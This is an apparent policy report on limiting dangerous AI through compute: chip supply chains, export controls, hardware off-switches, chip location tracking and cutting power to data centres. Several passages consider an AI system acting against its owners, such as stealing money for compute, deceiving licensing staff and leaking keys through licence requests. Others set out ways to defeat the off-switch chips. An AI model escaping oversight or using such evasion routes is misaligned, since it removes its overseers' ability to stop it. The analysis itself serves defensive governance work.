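AI makes such places easier to attack. On 19 August five federal agencies warned that hackers were using it to write attack programs for Siemens controllers in much less time and with much less expertise, according to The Straits Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*. On 30 November CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs such as ARTEX in which AI agents carry out several stages of a break-in. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents at government bodies and infrastructure operators. It stresses that these tools use familiar techniques against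 familiar weaknesses, but work faster and attack more targets.

Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), points out that skilled human attackers were scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets. Computing power is now cheap enough for agents to examine everybody's forgotten systems. He recommends removing every connection and feature that people don't need for their jobs, because an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to shut down a system may still take an hour.

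In the Monterrey intrusion, the AI model itself noticed the water utility's industrial gateway but failed to guess the passwords. A long random password would have kept even a better model from guessing it, but would not have stopped one that found a flaw in the gateway.

After the July attacks Harris's association urged its members in Arkansas to take their exposed controllers offline. He isn't sure how many did.

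## EUV lithography and the growth of an attacker's computing power

An attacker without enough chips could not use AI agents to attack every small town's exposed controllers, however good its software was. Governments can try to restrict the supply of the most advanced AI chips, which are all made with machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

Controlling EUV lithography machines works best against a government that wants to make its own chips. It is much less effective against a group that rents or smuggles a few hundred chips, and almost useless against an AI system that already runs in a data centre full of them.

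### From a droplet of tin to an AI chip

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits much as photographers used to print pictures. It coats a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a chemical that reacts to light, then projects a pattern of light onto it. Other machines etch away or fill in the parts the pattern marks. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers, which all have to line up.

Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines mostly use 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. A laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin and turns them into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so ten in a row pass on less than 3% of it. The light source therefore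 has to be very powerful and the mirrors nearly perfect.

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. According to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs $200 million to $300 million, and ASML makes about 70 a year. Samsung recently ordered roughly 20, more than a quarter of a year's output. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and all the optics come from one of them, Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, according to a blog post on longform.social.

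A company with EUV machines still has to learn to make good chips with them, and TSMC of Taiwan does this best. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the market for made-to-order chips at about 71% in the third quarter of 2025, with Samsung second at about 7%. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is even higher.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep a processor busy. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research estimated their shares in the second quarter of 2025 at 62% for SK hynix, 21% for Micron and 17% for Samsung. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory on a shared piece of silicon with thousands of tiny connections.

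More fabs would ease these chokepoints, but they take years to build. TSMC started building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. It took that long even though TSMC had long experience, was building in a friendly country and could buy any machine it wanted.

### What a cleverer engineer would still have to wait for

Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once dominated lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that nobody can "brute-force" their way into this technology. He says it takes decades of know-how to control stray particles and the hydrogen inside the machine. Much of that knowledge is probably in engineers' habits and was never written down, so an AI system could not simply read it.

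Physical trials are slow as well. Zeiss takes months to make and align a set of mirrors. A wafer typically spends about three months in an advanced fab, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait that long to learn whether the finished chips work. But engineers can test many changes at once and measure unfinished wafers, so they get far more than four results a year.

ASML spent some of its decades of EUV development on ideas that failed. A later company can skip those because it already knows which approach worked. But however well it plans, it still has to polish the mirrors and assemble the machine before a fab can print chips with it.

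### China's two routes

China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a Reuters report about a prototype in Shenzhen that fills nearly a whole factory floor. Its builders, who include former ASML engineers, finished it in early 2025, using some parts from second-hand machines. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The official target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

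The latest reports describe Chinese work on EUV lithography but no chips made with it. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described a prototype that had produced no chips. In October, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

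The same month, a startup called Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. It says 90% of the components are Chinese and that it can commercialise the technology in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that the company did not switch the device on at the exhibition, so all the figures are its own claims. ASML machines with 125 to 150 watts were still far too weak for volume production. The gap is probably wider still, because Langdao seems to measure the light where it is produced, while ASML measures what is left after a mirror has collected it.

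Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within ten years. Ahn suggests that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. He may be right, but the industry has underestimated China before. In 2025 ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to build an EUV machine, at a time when the Shenzhen prototype may already have been running.

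The second route is to get more out of DUV machines. A fab can split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used this method to make a 7-nanometre-class phone processor in 2023, and a more recent one comes close to the density of 5-nanometre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. Chris Mack, a lithography expert interviewed there, says the industry used to reckon that three DUV exposures cost about the same as one EUV exposure, which makes EUV cheaper than four or more.

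Each extra exposure also adds a chance of misalignment. Suppose every exposure spoils 1% of the chips and a design has 20 fine layers. Then 82% of the chips survive with one exposure per layer, but only 45% survive with four.

One industry official told The Korea Herald that "the economics simply don't work". That matters to a company that must make a profit, but a government that wants the chips badly enough can pay for the waste. The lack of EUV machines therefore limits how many advanced chips China can make, and at what price, more than whether it can make them.

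China still buys most of its DUV machines abroad. It took 33% of ASML's machines by number in 2025, down from 41% the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun producing a Chinese version of the most advanced DUV type. It plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. By comparison, James puts ASML's output at 130 a year.

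AI can help more with designing chips than with making them, because design happens on computers. Google has used AI to arrange the components of several generations of its AI chips, although other researchers dispute how much better the results were. A better design gets more work out of the same number of transistors, which partly makes up for older lithography, but a fab still has to make the chips.

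### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with versions of its chips that fell just below the limits. In 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes.

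In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* set out stricter checks for chip manufacturers and packaging firms. A few months earlier, investigators had found that TSMC had made processors, apparently ordered through another company, that ended up in Huawei's AI chips. Huawei got the processors without an EUV machine of its own because TSMC was wrong about who the customer was.

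The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States had to test samples first. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

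The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but the Chinese government wanted them to use Chinese chips and held back most imports. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the first H200s arrived in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason.

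Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would cover 600,000 chips only if they cost $4,000 each, and H200s normally sell for several times that. Either Nvidia sold most of the waiting chips at another time or to other buyers, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

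A shortage of chips protects defenders only while the people who control the supply want to maintain it. Months of lobbying by Nvidia had helped persuade Washington to allow H200 sales to China, and during 2026 the Chinese government did about as much as the American one to keep the chips out.

Smugglers get some chips through anyway. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. That range is too wide to judge with confidence how well the controls have worked.

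Customers who rent computing power do not need to import chips. The bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. That changed in November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from certain countries, including China. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad.

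The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share work. A company that rented 700 chips from each of five unconnected data centres would apparently stay below it, unless the bureau intervened. A front company that hid its owners might avoid the limit, although suppliers now have to ask who owns their customers. WilmerHale also doubts that the bureau has the legal authority for all of this, because the bureau had asked Congress for a law on remote access that never passed.

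### When the chips stay the same and the software improves

Even if the controls stopped an attacker from ever getting another chip, the attacker's effective compute would still grow, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer computing steps. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, effective compute doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months.

| Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time | Effective compute after two years | Time to make up for losing 90% of the chips |
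|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 9 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 36 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 3 months | 256 times | 10 months |

The lowest rate is close to the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times.

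The higher rates come from comparing models' scores on ability tests. They include gains from better training data and from training small models on the output of large ones. An attacker with few chips could train a small model this way only after somebody with many chips had built the large one.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the algorithmic gains it could explain to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing used, and small models had improved much more slowly. An attacker with few chips might therefore fall well short of the rates in the table. Researchers also need chips to test new ideas, so a real freeze would slow the search for better methods, unless AI systems became much better at choosing which ideas to test.

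Even at threefold growth a year, taking away nine-tenths of an attacker's chips delays it by only about two years. How much this helps depends on what defenders want. As long as they have ten times as many chips as the attacker and use the same methods, they have ten times the effective compute, so the controls preserve their lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued similarly in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that greater efficiency gives more people access to a given capability but also lets those with the most computing power move further ahead.

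A lead in computing power helps where defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses first. It helps less if the danger is a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, because the attacker has to reach that level only once, and scarce computing power just delays that.

### Three attackers

A government that wants its own supply of AI chips is the most constrained by limits on fabrication. It needs huge numbers of chips and has to keep replacing them as they fail or become obsolete. Problems at any stage of production, from the lithography machines' mirrors to the chips' memory, can delay it. Better software doesn't remove the need for volume if its rivals have the same software and more chips. But export controls also give it a strong reason to build an independent supply chain, and if it succeeds, the controls will no longer constrain it.

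A criminal or terrorist group can ignore most of this, because it needs far fewer chips and doesn't have to make them. With 750 rented H200s, about the number the new limit allows, it could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, assuming a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second from each chip. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to the research group Epoch AI, so the group could do only about a ninth of the work in that time. But if training efficiency has tripled every year since, an equally capable model would now take 56 times fewer operations to train, and the group could finish in two weeks.

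GPT-4 is far behind today's best models, so this example is not alarming in itself. But it shows that a limit on the number of chips allows more computing power every year unless somebody keeps lowering it. The group may not need to train a model, because it can download a free one and run it on a handful of chips. The group is constrained only if suppliers check their customers properly, and a good enough forgery might get past those checks.

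The third attacker is an AI system that acts against its owners' wishes on the chips it already runs on. These may be legally bought chips in an American data centre, so nothing has to be exported to it. It could increase its effective compute by improving its own software, and it might also break into other computers or rent some with stolen money. Limits on fabrication affect it only by capping how many chips there are in the world, and stopping production tomorrow would not remove the chips it already has. The owners would have to rely on more direct controls, such as control of the electricity supply or chips that need a licence to keep running.

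### Chips and enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Both are hard to make and, unlike algorithms, are physical objects that inspectors can count. The paper also argues that the amount of computing largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. It reports a correlation of over 95% between the computing used on a model and its scores on standard tests.

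Under their proposal, sellers would need a licence that identified each chip and its recipient, and owners would report every resale. Officials would visit data centres, with tamper-evident cameras as a backup, and confirm that supposedly scrapped chips had been destroyed. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) goes further and proposes hard caps on the computing used to train and run any AI system. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce these caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

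Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They rely on the threat of sabotage against rival superpowers. Their proposal is therefore more modest than the comparison with uranium suggests, but it also targets the attackers who need the fewest chips.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose this kind of nonproliferation policy. They argue that it gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that it would concentrate AI in a few organisations whose failure could then harm everyone. They favour making society more resilient instead. The falling cost of training is a strong objection to relying on chip controls permanently. It is a weaker objection to using them to gain a few years for installing defences that don't depend on out-thinking the attacker, provided somebody installs them in that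 time.

Chips also differ from uranium in ways that affect enforcement. An attacker can rent chips and use them over the internet, which is impossible with uranium. Uranium has few civilian buyers, so unusual orders are easy to notice, while thousands of ordinary companies want AI chips. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because they wear out, whereas uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years.

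The most important difference is that physics limits how far engineering can reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Nuclear inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for a weapon. If that amount fell to a third each year, as the computing needed for a given AI ability seems to, inspectors would be looking for about 100 grams after five years.

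## Chips that stop without a licence

Chip makers could add circuits that stop an AI chip unless somebody keeps renewing its licence to run. A stolen chip, unlike stolen enriched uranium, could then become useless to the thief. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes in detail how this could work. The switch would still be in the chip after a smuggler had sold it or an AI system had taken control of it, when limits on chip factories no longer help.

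Nobody has built a chip that stops working without a licence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews twenty ways of controlling AI through its hardware and lists off-switches among those that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

### A new number for every licence

Petrie's chip stops by default, because a chip that needed a signal to stop would not work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal.

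The chip starts up with a usage allowance of zero. A circuit on the chip generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner sends to whoever has authority over the chip. If the authority approves, it signs the number with its private key and returns the signature, which is the licence. The circuit checks the licence against a public key built into its wiring and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to the allowance. Every operation uses one unit, and when none are left, the circuit stops the part of the chip it controls.

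A copied licence fails because it is a signature on one particular number. If the chip's number was 5182 yesterday and is 7340 today, yesterday's licence doesn't match it, or the number on any other chip. An attacker could collect old licences and wait for a number to come up again. Petrie imagines a thousand circuits on each of a million chips, with two renewals a day for five years, which comes to about 3.7 trillion licences. (Petrie gives ten times as many, apparently by mistake.) Even with all of them, an attacker who could draw a billion new numbers a second would wait about three billion years for a match.

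This assumes that the numbers are random. If an attacker could disturb the generator so that it produced only a thousand different numbers, a thousand old licences would be enough to keep the circuit unlocked indefinitely. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness, and giving some circuits a serial number and a counter instead, so that they never repeat a number.

### Why one circuit is not enough

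An attacker could disable a single checking circuit, so Petrie would spread thousands of such circuits across the chip, each controlling something the chip can't do without, such as a junction that sends data left or right. Each of these "security blocks" needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

Here the attacker has to succeed every time and the defender only once, the reverse of the usual situation. An attacker who can disable a block without damaging the circuits beside it 99.9% of the time has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of doing so 10,000 times in a row. Petrie says in one place that the attacker would have to get past every block, and in another that a majority would be enough. The second may be closer to the truth, because manufacturers already sell chips with faulty sections switched off.

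The calculation also treats the blocks as independent. If all 10,000 had the same design, one flaw could unlock them all, much as one false screen fooled every signer at Bybit. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs. Some blocks would use different signature schemes, some would share a secret AES key with the authority, and some would use no cryptography.

### A state with the chips in its own laboratory

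The aim is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, so unlocking a handful would not count as a failure. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with about $1 billion and expert engineers. The more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that has the chips and works on them openly. The state might have helped design or manufacture them, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

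Attackers might look for parts of the chip that no block controls, rewire the blocks, or disturb them so that they skip a check. They might also forge licences, steal the signing key, or add a hidden flaw before the chip leaves the factory.

If rewiring each block took ten minutes, one machine would need about ten weeks to unlock a chip with 10,000 blocks and about 1,900 years to unlock 10,000 such chips. Ansari agrees that such physical attacks would not be worth the cost on thousands of chips, even for a state, and worries more about a flaw added during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip at once. Petrie proposes that auditors examine the design and take apart a random sample of finished chips. If one chip in a hundred had been altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, but the auditors would still have to recognise the alteration.

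Ansari also thinks 40,000 transistors is too few to protect each block against attackers who disturb it or measure its power consumption. Larger blocks would weaken the claim that the design adds almost nothing to a chip, but probably wouldn't overturn it. With ten times as many transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use 5% of an H100's transistors.

An alternative is to put one guarding processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. It would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker would only have to defeat it once. Ansari thinks a design can be imperfect as long as attacking it costs companies and criminals more than complying would, and a state's tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find.

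### Where a cleverer attacker gains

The off-switch relies on a secure signature scheme, honest designers and manufacturers, a well-guarded signing key, and the cost of altering chips on a large scale. Greater intelligence helps an attacker least with the last of these. A smarter attacker might design a better tool for rewiring chips, but someone would still have to build it and use it on each chip.

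A new mathematical idea could break a signature scheme, as happened with HAWK, and the damage would be harder to repair in these chips than in software. A browser can be updated to reject a broken scheme, but the blocks have the scheme in their wiring, so a forger could unlock every block that used it for the rest of the chip's life. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could break, so some blocks would need a quantum-resistant scheme.

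The blocks without cryptography would each hold 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows. To renew the licence, the block picks 50 of them at random, and the authority has to supply their values. After five years, somebody who had kept every licence would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. Petrie estimates that guessing them would take a year, because the block would add a one-second delay between guesses.

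That estimate seems to assume that the attacker keeps guessing at the same 50 bits. If restarting the block produces a new selection, some selections will consist mostly of bits the attacker already knows. The attacker either knows or guesses each required bit, so the chance of getting all 50 right is (¾)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. At two seconds per attempt, the attacker would succeed after about six weeks on average. A secret of 20,000 bits would raise this to about a thousand years, but the designers would have to choose that length before the chips were made.

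An attacker may not need to break any technical protection, because a front company that passes the authority's checks will receive genuine licences, which the chips will accept. Petrie leaves it to others to work out how the authority should decide. An AI system good at deception would probably find it easier to deceive the authority's staff than to defeat the chips.

### Finding out where a chip is

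The measures before the US Congress are much less restrictive. They are meant to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China, and most would only help officials locate a chip. The trade is large. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location by timing a signal, which cannot travel faster than light. Modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times its reply. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from a server in Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 17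 milliseconds to reply, and its new owner could not shorten that time.

A slow reply proves much less, because a poor connection also causes delays. An attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could also leave it on another device in Malaysia and move the chip elsewhere. But the method is cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, costing under $1 million over several years.

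A chip's location does not reveal who is using it remotely, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. It accepted existing business practices as security measures and let the Commerce Department waive some rules. But the House's China committee listed location verification among the main provisions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

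By November, the draft would have let companies comply through inspections, their own declarations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options offer very different protection, because a dishonest company can sign a false declaration but can't make a distant chip's reply travel faster than light.

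The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Both houses still had to pass that bill, as they have every year for half a century. The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

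In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, a chipmakers' group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Some industry groups also feared losing sales abroad. The bill's supporters reply that tracking would make it safer to sell chips to countries such as Malaysia. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could track the chips. They did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

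Nvidia's later actions support Foster. On 30 November it said that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to Nvidia. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

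Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for customers who don't comply. A smuggler is unlikely to keep the software running, so its main use may be to show that chips have gone missing.

### The chips already in use

Millions of chips already in use have no security blocks, and nobody can add any. Petrie has also proposed a version in firmware, the basic software inside a chip, using existing security hardware. It would be much quicker to introduce but easier to defeat, because an attacker could concentrate on a single point.

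Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. The controls would also need the support of the few companies that can make such chips, and a state that learned to make its own chips could leave them out.

Petrie cites research showing that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If this continued and every new chip had an off-switch, chips without one would provide less than 4% of the total after four years. But those older chips would be no less dangerous. If software efficiency tripled each year, an old chip that still worked would by then have 81 times its original effective compute.

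### Who holds the switch

A working off-switch would also give attackers a new target. If they destroyed every copy of the signing key, no chip could ever get another licence. A fault in the blocks could also stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. If hospitals and electricity companies depended on AI, either event could halt essential services in many countries at once.

Petrie recommends encrypted backups of the key in several places, and separate keys for different batches of chips. In an emergency, people could carry the random numbers and licences on a disk. Ansari describes a less drastic design that would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed instead of stopping it.

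Renewing licences also makes an air gap harder to maintain, because each request sends out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so a compromised chip could send out about 300 stolen 256-bit keys instead.

The authority could abuse the switch too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" that would let governments or an international body halt large AI projects. Ansari warns that established AI companies might influence the authority to shut out competitors, and that oppressive governments might misuse the button. Countries that import chips would also resist giving the United States a way to switch those chips off. By contrast, international nuclear inspectors work with the consent of the countries they visit and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

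Petrie would let several governments share the power to issue licences, so that each licence needed more than one signature. With five governments, requiring more signatures would make it harder to issue a licence using stolen keys, but easier for governments to block one by refusing to sign.

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must obtain to forge licences | Governments that must refuse to stop every chip |
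|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Backups don't help against a government that refuses to sign. Longer licences would give the other governments more time to negotiate, and engineers more time to restore a lost connection. But if a licence lasts a week, an AI system that has escaped its owners' control could keep running for up to a week after all five governments agreed to stop it.

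## Texas data centres and control of the electricity supply

An AI chip with no built-in off-switch still stops when it loses power. In 2025 Texas, where companies are building some of the world's largest data centres, passed a law that makes big users of electricity easier to cut off. In August 2026 its governor paused new grid connections for large data centres. These measures show that officials can control a data centre's electricity. Because both were meant to keep the grid stable, they are not evidence that anyone has planned to use this control against an AI system.

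### What Senate Bill 6 allows

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. If demand exceeds supply by too much, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. As a last resort, the operator orders firm load shed, which cuts off customers who expect uninterrupted power. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, ordered utilities to cut 20,000 megawatts, and millions of people lost power. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds of them from the cold.

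Lawmakers then began to worry about data centres. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites a forecast that electricity demand would grow by 130 to 150 gigawatts by 2030, compared with a 2024 peak of 86 gigawatts. It gives preventing "reliability risks" as the reason to act.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) has a curtailment rule for customers that connect at transmission voltage, the high voltage of long-distance power lines, after 31 December 2025. It exempts critical industrial users and critical gas facilities. Before any other such customer connects, the local utility must have a procedure for cutting that customer's load during firm load shed and must install any equipment the procedure requires. The law doesn't require a remote switch, although a utility might well choose one.

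Another rule applies to new or expanded sites of more than 75 megawatts, a threshold that regulators may lower. If such a site has backup generators that can meet at least half its demand, ERCOT can tell the utility to make the site either start the generators or reduce its load, but only after ERCOT has used almost all the reserves it can buy. The law also creates a voluntary scheme that pays large users to cut back in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

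ERCOT can therefore give the order, but only in an electricity shortage. These rules do not let it cut off a data centre because of what the computers are doing. They also let a site keep its servers running on diesel generators, which relieves the grid as much as shutting them down but leaves a serious gap for anyone trying to stop an AI system.

### The pause of August 2026

By the summer of 2026 ERCOT had requests to connect about 474 gigawatts of new load, more than five times the highest demand Texas had ever recorded. In a letter of 3 August, Governor Abbott (2026) wrote that data centres accounted for about 90% of the requests and that this growth could endanger the grid. He ordered an audit of all of them before any more could move forward. The chairman of the state's utility commission expects much of the requested load never to materialise, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First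 Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

ERCOT paused its final approval for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). Seventeen sites had completed every other step and were expected to draw a combined 6,608 megawatts within five years. Sites of 25 to 75 megawatts could still connect, as could large factories.

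Data centres already running could also keep operating, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects to scrutinize power*, adds exceptions for places outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, and for projects that generate all their own power.

Jacobs reports that only 28 of 377 data-centre companies replied when regulators earlier asked about their water and electricity. After the governor's order, 93% of 465 projects answered ERCOT's questions, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The two groups were not the same, but the difference is large enough to suggest that developers take a request seriously when they could be refused a connection for ignoring it.

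In September Abbott also stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing permits to data centres. He lost his bid for re-election on 3 November, and the agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November (Mesa 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The resumption did not settle ERCOT's separate hold on connections, which was tied to a check of each project's eligibility. ERCOT's report on that check is due on 10 December, and the utility commission plans to discuss it a week later. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own immediate moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

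### From the substation to the rack

Large-scale computing is hard to hide or to run from an ordinary electricity connection. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest AI data centre in operation. Its capacity was about 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Kern cites Epoch's estimate of 618 megawatts for six of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas.

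Power on this scale arrives on overhead lines at 100,000 volts or more. Transformers in a substation reduce the voltage, and smaller ones beside each building reduce it again, usually to a few hundred volts. The current then passes through a room of batteries to the server racks, where power supplies reduce the voltage to the one volt or so that a chip uses.

Opening a breaker at the substation doesn't necessarily stop the servers. Backup batteries typically last 5 to 15 minutes, which is long enough for diesel generators to start, and the fuel on site often lasts a day or two. In July 2024 a power line fault in northern Virginia made data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switch to backup power almost at once. Some halls used for training AI models have much less backup, because training can resume from the last saved copy of the model.

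A 245-megawatt site running on its generators would burn about 66,000 litres of diesel an hour, or roughly two road tankers' worth. Once its tanks were empty, police could keep it switched off by blocking the road to fuel tankers.

Cutting the power closer to the chips works faster. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires, that disconnects the servers from the mains, the batteries and the generators at once. But the button is inside the building, so it is useful only if somebody there is willing and able to press it.

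### A million copies and a hundred

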